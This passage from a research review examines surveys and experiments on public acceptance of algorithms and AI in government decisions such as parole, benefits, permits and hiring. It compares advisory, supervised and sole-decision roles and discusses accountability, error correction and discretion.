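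Because of this uncertainty, comparing the Rutgers survey with an earlier one can't establish whether American opinion on algorithms in parole has hardened since 2018. That year the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked whether it was acceptable to use an algorithm to assess the risk posed by people up for parole. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that 42 percent found it acceptable and 56 percent unacceptable. The Rutgers figure of 26 percent is much lower, but it leaves out everyone who would give AI a larger role than assistance, and most of them would presumably have told Pew that a risk score was acceptable. Including them puts the Rutgers figure somewhere between 26 and 55 percent, and Pew's figure is near the middle of that range.

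### Parliaments and community decisions

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked people in the United Kingdom and Japan about using AI in the legislature. They ran the survey through online panels in November 2024 and analysed the 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents who had answered all the relevant questions. Respondents rated two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"): "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

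| Country | AI supports parliamentarians | AI or robots take the decisions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.12 | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| Japan | 2.48 | 2.21 | 0.27 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. In the UK, almost half the respondents chose the most negative answer for AI that supports members of parliament (MPs), and nearly four in five chose it for AI or robots that make the decisions. In Japan, answers about AI that supports MPs were spread more evenly over the scale, but most respondents also disliked the idea of letting AI or robots decide.

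Nearly 80 percent of British respondents chose 1 when asked about letting AI or robots decide. With an average of 1.40 and a standard deviation of 0.86, no more than about 8 percent can have supported it (a 4 or a 5). By the same reasoning, at most about a fifth can have supported AI assistance. Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, a press release about the study, reports that 80 percent of British respondents oppose letting AI or robots decide. That is close to the share who chose 1, and adding those who chose 2 would bring total opposition to between 85 and 90 percent.

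The two statements differ in more than the AI's role, since only the first describes the decisions as "better" and only the second mentions robots. A fairer pair would have been "AI advising MPs on decisions" and "AI making decisions instead of MPs", and the British fall of 0.72 might then have been smaller. However, the wording makes the opposition to advice more striking, because almost half of British respondents gave AI advice the lowest possible rating even though it was described as an improvement. The wording alone doesn't produce a large fall, since the fall was much smaller among Japanese respondents, who read a translation of the same pair.

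People who were more favourable to one use tended to be more favourable to the other, with a correlation of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This gives some support to the assumption behind cumulative acceptance, but leaves room for exceptions. British university graduates distinguished between the roles more than other people did. Pickering and colleagues found that graduates rated AI support for MPs 0.29 points higher than otherwise similar non-graduates did, but rated AI decisions slightly lower. People in the UK with more trust in government were more favourable to MPs who use AI, but no more favourable to AI that replaces MPs, which makes sense if they trust the politicians themselves.

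In all these surveys, the alternative to an AI is somebody else, whether a parole board, a recruiter or an MP. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help steer AI, also gave people the option of deciding for themselves. It asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy in 2026, in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and two-thirds were under 35. They were also more urban and more active online than the general population, so the percentages don't represent the world's population.

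When asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, 49.7 percent of respondents chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, but only 8.4 percent wanted a human to do so. If an AI had been as welcome as a human in this role, its share would have risen by less than five percentage points. Most of the reluctance to let an AI decide was therefore reluctance to let anyone else decide, and a question that offered only an AI decider would have made all of it look like opposition to AI.

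The choice of helper supports this reading. For decisions about local services, 46.7 percent wanted help from an AI and 35.8 percent from a human. For spending local taxes, the figures were 47.8 and 28.0 percent. These participants preferred an AI helper to a human one, even though they preferred a human decider to an AI by more than two to one. A general dislike of AI could not produce that pattern. Because the participants were recruited online, they may be unusually keen on AI help.

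Participants chose what they would *most* like, so the 8.4 percent doesn't measure how many people accept representative government. Most people put up with decisions that others make for them. "I decide, with help" is an attractive answer when the decision is about a new playground, but it isn't an option for the warehouse worker's disability claim or a prisoner's parole. An official, an algorithm or some mixture of the two has to make those decisions, so the result is probably more informative about local democracy than about public administration.

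Of the same participants, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide. Some of them may have a low opinion of their representatives. Nearly half of all participants said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. But people who think an AI would do better than politicians may still prefer to decide for themselves, which was an option in this survey.

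### Why choosing gives a steeper fall than rating

The Swiss survey allows the most direct comparison of the two formats, because the same people answered both kinds of question about the same seven decisions. They chose the best arrangement for each decision and also rated how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". In 2023, 31.5 percent called this rather or definitely acceptable and 15.7 percent were neutral, but only 6.7 percent chose AI alone as the best arrangement. A news report on this survey could therefore put acceptance of AI decisions at about a third or at one in fifteen, depending on which question it cited.

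Part of the gap arises because a choice shows only which arrangement a person prefers, not how strongly, so a mild preference that most people share looks overwhelming. Suppose ten people rate two versions of the benefit office from 1 to 5. Nine give the caseworker with AI advice a 4 and the AI alone a 3, and the tenth does the reverse. The averages differ modestly, at 3.9 and 3.1, but if the ten must choose, advice wins by 90 percent to 10. If the nine felt much more strongly and gave advice a 5 and the AI alone a 1, the averages would move apart to 4.8 and 1.3, but the choice would still be 90 to 10.

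The Swiss figures have a second possible explanation. The rating question did not mention whether a human would check the AI's decision, and some respondents may have assumed one would. The totals are consistent with this. In 2023, 32.7 percent chose an AI decision with or without human oversight, close to the 31.5 percent who called an AI decision acceptable. In 2022 the two figures were 37.9 and 35.8 percent. If these are largely the same people, the answers to the two questions hardly conflict, and most of those who accept "a decision by an AI" want a human to check it. Baumann and colleagues don't report how the people who called an AI decision acceptable answered the other question, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.

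People's choices also depend on the alternatives offered. In the Global Dialogue, 33 percent chose an AI that quickly applies existing rules over a longer meeting in person. When another option was to decide for themselves with an AI's help, 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide on their behalf. The two questions describe the AI's task differently, and applying existing rules sounds more modest than making decisions. Still, many people who would not pick an AI from a full list of options seem to prefer one to a longer meeting.

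A vague compromise can attract most respondents, even if they disagree about who should have the final say. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March how they would want a medical scan read if an AI tool were proven to be more accurate than a human. Of those surveyed, 81 percent chose a combination of AI and human, 14 percent a human alone and 3 percent AI alone. Reading a scan is not a government decision, but an official survey could easily use the same format. "A combination" could mean that a doctor reads the scan and glances at the program's answer, or that the doctor signs off on the program's answer without checking it. The 3 percent figure also doesn't show how many patients would object if AI did read their scans alone.

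Rating scales can also give results as stark as those from any of the choice questions, as Pickering and colleagues' British figures show. The British fall of 0.72 points is about twice the fall in approval in the EU experiment when politicians lost the power to rewrite the AI's budget. One reason may be that the British respondents, unlike those in the EU experiment, rated both roles one after the other, which encourages people to show a difference in their ratings. But the Japanese respondents also saw both roles, and their fall of 0.27 is no larger than many of those in the experiments. So the format can enlarge a fall, but it can't create a large one where people see little difference between the roles.

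### Where the largest fall lies

If people objected only to losing the human's final say, acceptance should stay steady while the algorithm advises and drop when it starts to decide. The table shows how many percentage points acceptance falls at each step. The British row generously counts everyone who did not choose "do not support at all" as accepting the role. In the Global Dialogue, "advice" means help for the participants themselves rather than for an official.

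| Survey and decision | Fieldwork | From no algorithm to advice | From advice to the next role offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues, seven decisions | Early 2022 | 18 | 42 |
| Baumann and colleagues, seven decisions | Summer 2023 | 26 | 41 |
| Rutgers University, parole | July 2026 | 45 to 54 | 26 |
| Rutgers University, hiring | July 2026 | 45 to 54 | 34 |
| Pickering and colleagues, UK parliament | November 2024 | Almost 50 | About 30 |
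| Collective Intelligence Project, community decisions | 2026 | At most 47 | 50 |

In Switzerland, support falls most when the algorithm goes from advising to deciding under supervision, whereas in the American and British surveys it falls most when the algorithm is given any role. Swiss opinion on prisoner release may follow the American pattern, since support falls by about 40 points when the AI is first given a role. That would be the largest fall unless more than 40 percent chose AI advice, which would leave fewer than 20 percent for the two answers that give the AI more power.

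Where acceptance falls most depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the scale. In one chart, Baumann and colleagues merge their two middle answers into "human-AI collaboration", which leaves three answers instead of four. Acceptance in 2023 then drops from 73 percent for collaboration to 7 percent for AI alone, a fall of 67 points at the last step. With all four answers, the same responses show a fall of 26 points at that step. A headline saying that the public rejects only decisions made by AI alone may therefore reflect a questionnaire with a single broad answer between "human" and "AI".

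The large falls at the first step are harder to explain away, because "no AI at all" means much the same in every questionnaire. They are also hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which using an algorithm to advise officials usually reduced acceptance only a little and sometimes made a process seem fairer. Timing may partly explain the difference, since those German and American respondents took part in 2022 or earlier and wanting no AI became more common in Switzerland soon afterwards. The wording may matter too. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described a computer that makes predictions, whereas Americans who read "AI" in 2026 may think of a chatbot.

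The surveys also ask whether there should be an algorithm in the first place, usually after a single line of description. In the experiments, an agency has already decided to use one, and respondents read how the whole process works before judging it. A person can easily oppose using an algorithm and still find nothing unfair about a parole hearing in which the board looked at a risk score. The surveys are more useful to a government that wants to know whether voters would back a new system, while the experiments are more useful to one that already runs such a system and wants to know how people would judge its decisions.

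## What people accept when human and algorithm decide together

In 2023, two-thirds of Swiss respondents wanted a human and an AI to share the work of making a decision, but that leaves open who does which part. An agency deciding the warehouse worker's disability claim could choose from at least five such "hybrid" arrangements.

| Arrangement | In the benefit office | Who has the final say | If the caseworker does nothing |
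|---|---|---|---|
| The human picks from the algorithm's proposals | The program proposes three support packages and the caseworker picks one | The caseworker, but only among the three unless he may reject them all | The worker waits |
| The human approves a single proposal | The program drafts a refusal, which the caseworker signs or replaces | The caseworker | The worker waits |
| The algorithm decides and a human can overturn it | The program refuses the claim and the caseworker has ten days to reverse this | The caseworker, if he steps in in time | The refusal stands |
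| The two split the cases | The program settles clear claims and passes on the rest | The program for clear claims, the caseworker for the others | Clear claims go through and the others wait |
| Each has a share of the weight | The program's score and the caseworker's score make up a total | Neither for certain, since it depends on the formula and the scores | The worker waits |

Even when a human makes the choice, the algorithm can have a lot of power over it by leaving out options. If the program never proposes retraining, the worker won't get it, even though a caseworker picks her package.

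When a human and an algorithm divide the cases between them, it matters which cases the algorithm decides. An algorithm that can approve clearly valid claims but must send every likely refusal to a human never turns anyone down by itself. If it can also refuse clearly invalid claims, it decides alone for the people who would most want to argue with someone. A survey could describe both versions as "AI handles the routine cases".

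### Dividing up the weight

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector* (2024), by Haesevoets, Verschuere, Van Severen and Roets, compared AI with politicians, citizens and human experts, because policy decisions usually involve several groups of people. In three studies, people in the UK said how much weight AI and each of these groups should have in public decisions, and what role AI should play.

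They wanted AI to have considerably less weight than any of the three human groups, but did not want to exclude it. They also preferred an AI that gives these groups input and advice to one that decides by itself, and thought AI was better suited to decisions that are not very ideological than to divisive ones.

People may give AI some weight partly because they are reluctant to exclude any possible participant. In *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025) left AI out and found that people still wanted all three human groups to take part, with different weights. That reluctance doesn't explain why AI received the smallest share.

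The same small share of votes can also give an AI very different amounts of power. Suppose politicians have 30 percent of the votes on a new bypass, citizens 25, experts 30 and AI 15, and a majority wins. On any yes-or-no question, at least two of the three human groups must agree, and any two have at least 55 percent, so the AI can never change the result. Now suppose politicians have 40 percent, citizens 20, experts 25 and AI still 15. If citizens and experts oppose the politicians, they have 45 percent against 40, and the AI's vote decides the result. Respondents who assign AI 15 percent could therefore be asking for an AI that never affects the result or one that sometimes decides it.

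Participants also thought that AI added less to a decision's legitimacy than the human groups did. They thought that AI, like human experts, contributed more through good results (output) than through citizens' influence (input) or a fair process (throughput). This suggests that people see AI as something like a technical expert, whom they may want to consult but not be governed by. In the EU budget experiment, however, AI alone scored lower than politicians even on output.

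### Human involvement against accuracy, cost and appeals

People who are asked to divide the weight in a decision between a human and an algorithm can choose more human involvement without giving anything up. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment in which respondents had to make trade-offs. It ran from 19 to 23 December 2019 with an online panel of 2,143 people who resembled the UK population in the 2011 census. The analysis covers 1,958 of them, because the researchers excluded 185 who had seen a display error.

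Respondents compared two systems for processing permit applications side by side and picked the one they preferred. Everyone made five choices about work visas. Half then made five more about residents' parking permits based on where people live, which leaves the local council little discretion. The other half considered parking permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which leaves the council a lot of discretion.

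Every system used an algorithm, so nobody could choose a purely human process. An administrator always processed the application, either "with 100% of the decision made by the computer algorithm" or with 75, 50 or 25 percent made by it. Horvath and colleagues call all these systems hybrid, but at 100 percent the administrator has no part in the decision, so the algorithm seems to have a sovereign role.

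The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a system's chance of being chosen.

| Change | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision from 0 to 25% | +1 (not detectable) | +1 (not detectable) | +4 (weak evidence) |
| Human share from 0 to 50% | +3 (weak evidence) | +1 (not detectable) | +1 (not detectable) |
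| Human share from 0 to 75% | +4 | +3 (weak evidence) | +1 (not detectable) |
| Algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application from £100 to £10 | +8 | +18 | +18 |
| Cost per application from £1,000 to £10 | +20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Appeal possible | +9 | +11 | +12 |
| Details of the algorithm available on request | +3 | +5 | +3 |
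| Personal data not kept or shared | Not tested | +7 | +8 |

Human involvement had a small effect on acceptance. Giving officials a 75 percent share of the visa decision increased acceptance half as much as raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, and less than half as much as allowing appeals. The gap between human involvement and appeals was wider in the parking tasks. The effects on perceived fairness were even smaller. The only evidence that a 75 percent human share made a system seem fairer was weak and came from the visa task.

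Cost mattered more for parking than for visas, possibly because the cost shown on the visa screen was the government's, while in the paper's list of features it is the applicant's.

When officials had wide discretion over parking, support peaked at a human share of 25 percent. Horvath and colleagues conclude that respondents preferred to cap human involvement at that level. The evidence is thin, because the peak is one of nine estimates for human involvement and is significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5. Support was also no lower for systems with a 50 or 75 percent human share than for those with none. At most, the result shows that people preferred a small human share to a large one, and it gives no sign that they wanted officials out of the process.

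A possible reason is that wide discretion lets an official favour some neighbours over others. If a permit depends on how seriously the official takes someone's duty to care for her mother, a fixed procedure may look safer. Respondents in the experiment were not asked for their reasons.

Horvath and colleagues had also expected human involvement to make up for a system's flaws. If people want officials to catch mistakes, a large human share of the decision should help most when the algorithm is wrong one time in five. The researchers found little sign of this. They estimated 66 combinations of human involvement with another feature, and about three should have passed the usual 5 percent test by chance alone. The only one that passed was in the parking task with little discretion, where a £100 cost put people off less when officials made 75 percent of the decision. Most of these estimates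 have a margin of error of four to six points, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

Human involvement in visa decisions also mattered more to some people than to others. Before the experiment, respondents had said whether they would rather use a smartphone app or deal with an administrator for tasks such as renewing a passport. Among those who leaned towards the administrator, systems without any human share won 47 percent of their visa comparisons and those with a 75 percent share won 54 percent. App users chose at about the same rate whatever the human share. (An appendix table puts their support for systems with no human share at 60 percent. This is probably a misprint for 50, since the text says "near 50%" and the rates in a two-way choice must average about 50.)

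### Saying plainly who decides

As the experiment was worded, an administrator who makes 25 percent of a decision could be deciding one application in four, checking a quarter of each form or contributing a quarter of a score. The effects may be small because respondents didn't know what they would gain from a larger percentage.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, a newer experiment, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) described the human's role in words. Between late May and September 2026, they asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose, eight times each, which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. In some systems the AI decided alone. In others it screened the applicants and a human decided among those who passed, or it made suggestions and a human decided. The design is close enough to the British one for a comparison, although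 it concerns employers rather than governments.

| Change | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From "AI decides alone" to "AI suggests, human decides" | +28.7 |
| From "AI decides alone" to "AI screens applicants first, human decides" | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30 to 10% | +28.5 |
| Human review available after a rejection | +15.6 |
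| Human evaluation available from the start, on request | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation of the decision | +12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | +6.8 |

Among the American job seekers, having a human decide mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. In the British visa task, a 75 percent human share had less than a quarter of the effect of raising accuracy from 80 to 99 percent. Each additional point of accuracy also raised support more among the job seekers, by about 1.4 percentage points compared with 0.9 in the visa task. But the effect of human involvement was about seven times as large as in the visa task, so a stronger response to all the features can't explain the difference.

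The job seekers were judging systems that might evaluate them, while few of the British respondents would ever apply for a British work visa. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because many of them could need a parking permit, and human involvement mattered no more for permits than for visas. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked their American participants whether they would want a procedure in their own case and whether they would want it for the public, and the answers did not seem to differ. The countries, the decisions and the six and a half years between the two experiments could all matter. The wording seems at least as important, since respondents can tell who has the final say from "human decides" but not from "75%".

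If people care about who has the final say in their own case, it is odd that having an AI screen applicants before a human decides scored only 3 points below having a human make every decision. Applicants whom the AI screens out never reach the human, so the AI alone decides their cases. The job seekers may have expected to pass the screening. Or they may have read "human decides" without considering the applicants who are screened out, in which case an agency could win over many people with a phrase that is true only of those who pass.

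The results for appeals give a rough idea of how much people value a human's power to overturn the AI's decision. A human review after a rejection added 15.6 points, a little over half as much as having a human decide after the AI's suggestions. That is an average over all the systems, including those in which a human had already decided, so it doesn't show exactly how much a review adds when the AI decides alone. Applicants also have to request an appeal, whereas an official with the power to overturn could act without a request.

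In the British experiment the order was reversed, and appeals had the larger effect, at 9 to 12 points compared with at most 4 for human involvement. "Appeal of decision is possible" is easy to understand and gives the applicant something to do, even though it doesn't specify who hears the appeal. Respondents who struggled to understand the percentages may have relied on it as the clearest promise that a person would look at a disputed case.

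### Does the human have to look at the case?

An official can have the final say and still follow the computer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, from 2022 or earlier, makes it possible to separate the effect of having the final say from the effect of analysing each case. The human with the final say usually followed the computer in one arrangement and analysed every case in another. The table shows how much perceived fairness rose at each step, starting from the computer alone, on the experiment's scale from 1 to 7.

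| Setting | A human gains the final say but usually follows the computer | The human also analyses every case |
|---|---|---|
| All three | +0.20 | +0.36 |
| Policing | +0.24 | +0.28 |
| School admissions | +0.16 | +0.43 |
| Refugees | +0.23 | +0.35 |

Nearly two-thirds of the total gain of 0.56 points came from the second step, in which the human always does an analysis instead of usually following the computer. The gain from this step is detectable in each of the three settings. The gain from the first step is detectable when the settings are combined, but not for policing or refugees alone. Part of the second gain arises because participants expected more accurate decisions from a human who always does an analysis (5.20 out of 7, compared with 5.01). A difference in fairness remained after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for expected accuracy.

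In the court experiments by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, even minimal scrutiny by a judge closed the fairness gap. The experiment they had completed by September 2025 compared a thorough review with a brief one and collected more than 4,800 observations, according to ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam.

The two findings may be compatible. A judge who reviews a case briefly still looks at it, but an official who "usually" follows the computer leaves most cases unexamined. People may accept a brief review and object only when there is none. The setting could also matter, because a judge's authority may reassure people in a way an immigration officer's doesn't.

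Chen and colleagues warn that this allows "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A government that wanted approval at the lowest cost would have little reason to fund a thorough review if a brief one satisfied the public. Public approval of a human reviewer is therefore poor evidence that the review is good.

Two experiments found no significant difference in perceived fairness between an algorithm supervised by a human and one that worked alone. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In the first, by a different Wang and colleagues, the human supervised every decision. In the second, Yurrita's own, the human supervised only the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence.

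Yurrita and colleagues then ran an experiment with 223 people, preregistered in December 2023. Participants read about a city that, like Amsterdam, looks for illegal holiday rentals. The city used either an algorithm alone or an algorithm and a human together. Participants thought the combination was more capable and better disposed towards the people it investigates, and there were signs that they also thought it had more integrity. People who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker tended to find the process fairer. The benefit of adding a human therefore seems to depend on whether people believe that this person is competent and honest, and a vague "supervisor" may give them little reason to believe either.

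### Deciding or being able to overturn

*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, April 2026) compared a human who decides with a human who supervises. In this "Wizard of Oz" study, 43 people used a self-service kiosk like one a town hall might install. The kiosk appeared to work by itself, but researchers secretly operated part of it.

Each participant did two tasks, renewing an identity card and applying for social housing. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the study, describes the housing task as a father's request for an extra room for his son's visits, which an official may grant or refuse. Participants met one of three arrangements:

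| Arrangement | What happens at the kiosk | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | The AI decides and announces the result | The AI |
| AI with human supervision | The AI decides, and a civil servant then confirms or rejects the decision | The civil servant |
| Human with AI advice | The AI recommends a decision, and a civil servant reviews the case and decides | The civil servant |

Ratings of fairness and of willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between the arrangements. This is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, because each arrangement had only about 14 participants. With groups of that size, a study has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, nearly twice the largest effect in the EU budget experiment. The study could easily have missed even a difference between AI alone and a human who decides.

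The interviews are more informative. Participants valued human involvement but wanted it to be more than symbolic. They wanted to talk through their circumstances before the decision, and to talk again afterwards to help them appeal. OwnYourAI's summary adds that many accepted AI alone for the identity card but wanted a person for the housing request. It also reports that participants often thought the AI was in charge even when a civil servant had the final say. If so, the civil servant's powers made little difference to their experience because they never saw anyone use them. Some participants suggested showing the civil servant's name and picture or offering a video call.

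The supervised arrangement in this study is stricter than many real ones because the civil servant has to confirm each decision. Both mixed arrangements therefore have a human in the loop, and they differ mainly in whether the AI's output counts as a decision or a recommendation. A version with a human on the loop, where the AI's decisions take effect unless the civil servant intervenes, would test more directly whether people care who has to act.

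Questions that put the roles side by side provide the best evidence that people distinguish between them. In the Swiss survey of 2023, 41 percent preferred that a human decide with AI advice, and 26 percent preferred that an AI decide while a human always checks. A human looks at every case in both arrangements, so the gap suggests that many people care who makes the decision as well as whether a human examines it.

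It is less clear whether people notice the distinction when they meet only one arrangement, as a benefit claimant would. Nagtegaal (2021, cited in Yurrita and colleagues) found that, for complex tasks, people preferred a mix of human and algorithm to a human alone when they compared the two directly, but the preference disappeared when separate groups each judged one arrangement.

A better test would show several hundred people per group the same benefit claim, with the same amount of human review. One group would read that the caseworker writes the decision after seeing the program's recommendation, and another that the program's decision takes effect after ten days unless the caseworker overturns it. Based on the existing experiments, the difference in acceptance is more likely to be small than large, because people who see only one arrangement seem to respond mainly to whether somebody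 has looked at the case, which a caseworker can do in either role.

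## Why people want a human to keep the final say

People may have different reasons for wanting a caseworker to settle the warehouse worker's claim. Some want somebody to blame if the program wrongly refuses her, and others want somebody to notice the mistake before the refusal letter goes out. An agency could partly satisfy the first group by printing an official's name on the letter, but it would probably need more staff to satisfy the second.

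According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify eight roles that people may expect a human in the loop to play. These include correcting errors, treating the people concerned with dignity and being accountable for the result. Others, such as preserving human jobs, have less to do with the decision itself. Two further reasons are more political: citizens should keep control of their government and be able to challenge it, and those who must live under a decision should make it.

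Researchers have different kinds of evidence for these reasons. They can *manipulate* a reason, for instance by telling only half the respondents that an official must answer for mistakes. They can also measure a *mediator*, a belief through which an effect may occur. For example, they change who decides, ask respondents whether anyone seems responsible, and calculate how much of the fall in acceptance is associated with the answers. This is weaker evidence than manipulation, because someone who dislikes an arrangement tends to rate it badly on everything. Respondents can also *state* a reason when an interviewer asks. Sometimes researchers only *suppose* a reason to explain a result.

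In Naomi Aoki's online experiment in Japan, from 2021 or earlier, respondents had more trust in an AI that helps to draw up care plans if they were assured that humans were still involved in the decisions. Schmager, Grøder and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services*, describe the influence of such information as significant and positive. But Aoki varied only the human's presence, so respondents could have welcomed it for any of the five reasons.

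### Someone has to answer for the decision

If a caseworker signs a wrongful refusal, the person refused can ask him to explain it and his superiors can discipline him, which gives him a reason to be careful. Nobody can discipline a program that makes the same mistake, and its programmers, the company that sold it, the agency's managers and the minister can each blame the others. In the worst case, nobody answers for the refusal, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

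*Capable but Amoral* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) measured how much responsibility people assign to a human and to an AI that do the same job. In the study, 428 people recruited through Prolific played drone operators in a computer simulation. Some had to shoot down a terrorist's drone where it would kill the fewest bystanders. Others had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. They had 30 seconds to choose among three places, for example one with an 83 percent chance of saving 34 people and another with a 51 percent chance of saving 87.

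Every participant made four such decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. The human's and the AI's suggestions were equally good. For some participants, the expert was an adviser who recommended a place and left the choice to them (an advisory role). For the rest, the expert was a decider whose choice they could veto (a co-decision role with a human on the loop).

| Participants' rating | Human expert | AI | AI compared with human, in standard deviations |
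|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility for the harm (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.64 | −1.0 |
| Moral trust (sincerity, integrity and so on) | 5.00 | 4.46 | −0.3 |
| Trust in ability | 5.15 | 5.66 | +0.5 |
| Trust overall | 5.11 | 5.36 | +0.2 |

The gap in responsibility is one standard deviation, nearly twice the largest effect in the EU budget experiment. Participants shifted some of the responsibility to the AI's programmer (3.69) and its seller (3.81), but held each of them less responsible than the human expert.

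Tolmeijer and colleagues compared an expert that only advised participants with one that made decisions they could veto. This made no detectable difference to how responsible the expert seemed or how far participants trusted it. But participants had the final say in both versions, and the instructions told them that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome. The study therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to who has the final say, because no participant saw an AI whose decisions nobody could veto.

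The experiment also doesn't show that people reject an AI because it can't take responsibility. Tolmeijer and colleagues varied whether the expert was a human or an AI and measured responsibility as an outcome. In the first two decisions, participants overruled the AI about as often as the human. In the third they overruled the AI 39 percent of the time and the human 46 percent, and in the fourth 38 and 43 percent. So people can consider an AI hardly responsible and still follow it, at least while they carry the responsibility themselves. A drone game with participants who were 26 years old on average is also quite different from decision-making in a benefit office.

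A vignette experiment in China, from 2025 or earlier, comes closer. In it, 978 people imagined that they would soon receive a welfare subsidy. An AI system called "Welfare Calculation" would work out the amount, and staff at the Social Security Bureau would confirm it. The scenarios varied in who had to explain the decision and answer for mistakes (the AI itself, the company that developed it, or the officials who operated it) and in who supervised them (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant judged three random combinations.

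Participants gave the highest ratings for trust, acceptance and fairness when the officials had to answer for the decision, and the lowest when the AI did. The differences were small. On trust, the officials scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than the developers, and the reported advantage of human agents over the AI was only 0.03. The study varied who was accountable but not who decided, since the bureau's staff confirmed the amount in every version. The results therefore suggest that people want an official to answer for an AI-assisted decision, but they don't show that this is why people want an official to make it.

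The effects may be so small partly because nothing went wrong in these vignettes. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats*, which reports three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China, supports this explanation. Accountability mattered most for legitimacy when the AI's decision left citizens worse off, while effectiveness mattered more when the outcome was good for them. A claimant who has just been refused has much more use for an official who must answer for the decision than one who gets her money within a day.

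In an experiment conducted in China before October 2024, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025, *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness*) described errors in public decisions to 1,098 citizens. Respondents assigned less blame when an AI had made the decision, as the idea of a responsibility gap predicts, but also when an AI had only assisted. If the public wants a human to keep the final say so that somebody will take the blame, an algorithm that only advises an official still weakens that arrangement. It also gives agencies that expect to make mistakes a reason to buy such an algorithm, to reduce the blame.

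### Someone can catch mistakes

A human check improves decisions if it removes more errors than it adds. Suppose the benefit program gets 100 of every 1,000 claims wrong. A caseworker who corrects 60 of these errors but overturns 20 of the 900 correct results leaves 40 + 20 = 60 errors. A caseworker who corrects only 20 errors and overturns 45 correct results leaves 80 + 45 = 125, more than the 100 the program made alone.

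People seem to expect a human to catch errors. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, from 2022 or earlier, measured how accurate participants expected decisions to be. These expectations partly explained why participants thought it fairer for an official to analyse every case alongside the computer.

Horvath and colleagues' 2019 experiment, a more direct test, gives this reason little support. People did not clearly want more human involvement when the algorithm made more mistakes, though the percentages describing the human's share were hard to interpret.

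Some people give the reason unprompted. In Norway in 2022, Schmager and colleagues asked 20 people to think aloud while looking at a mock-up of a welfare agency's website. The website asked users to let the agency run a model it was developing on their data, to predict how long their sick leave would last. Case handlers would use the prediction to focus their efforts, which could spare some people unnecessary meetings. Nineteen of the 20 agreed. Many of the participants' comments were about the case handler. One participant pointed out that the AI's rating might be wrong and added, "With a person, you can explain what is wrong".

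In that participant's account, the applicant finds the mistake, and the official listens and corrects it. In most experiments, by contrast, an official checks a program's output against a file. If the worker's doctor forgot to send the second scan, a caseworker could study the file closely and not find out, but he would learn of it in a short phone call.

The interviews show which reasons occur to people but not how common those reasons are. The mock-up may have suggested this reason, since it included a chart that presented the case handler as integral to the process. Norwegians also trust their government more than people in most countries do. Several participants gave this trust as their reason for agreeing, and one described being "super naïve to the government".

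### A person can understand an unusual case

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains why a human's final say might matter even if the program rarely errs by its own standards. Algorithms follow rules set before a case comes up, so they can't adapt to new or marginal circumstances. But people expect a government to respond to the individual. If the warehouse worker nurses her brother at night, the program might still find that she could do a desk job on the night shift, because the form has no box for the brother. A caseworker who hears about him can see that this finding is absurd.

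The paper argues for an explanation of why the public objects to algorithms and illustrates it with protesters' slogans such as "Families over Algorithms", but it does not test what the public thinks. Its argument is strongest against programs that score a fixed set of fields. A current language model can read a letter about the brother and take him into account, but it still needs permission to depart from the rules, and an agency may be more willing to give that permission to an official.

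A related idea is that a person can treat the applicant with respect. Someone who has lost her income may want to be heard by someone who can understand what that means, even if the answer is no.

The best evidence on discretion comes from Finland. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports survey experiments on algorithms in child protection, with a representative sample of 3,245 citizens and with 842 top-level public administrators. The experiments varied whether humans had discretion over the decision and whether the algorithm was transparent. Human discretion and transparency both raised perceived legitimacy. The effects were larger among the administrators, who may value a power that officials like themselves hold.

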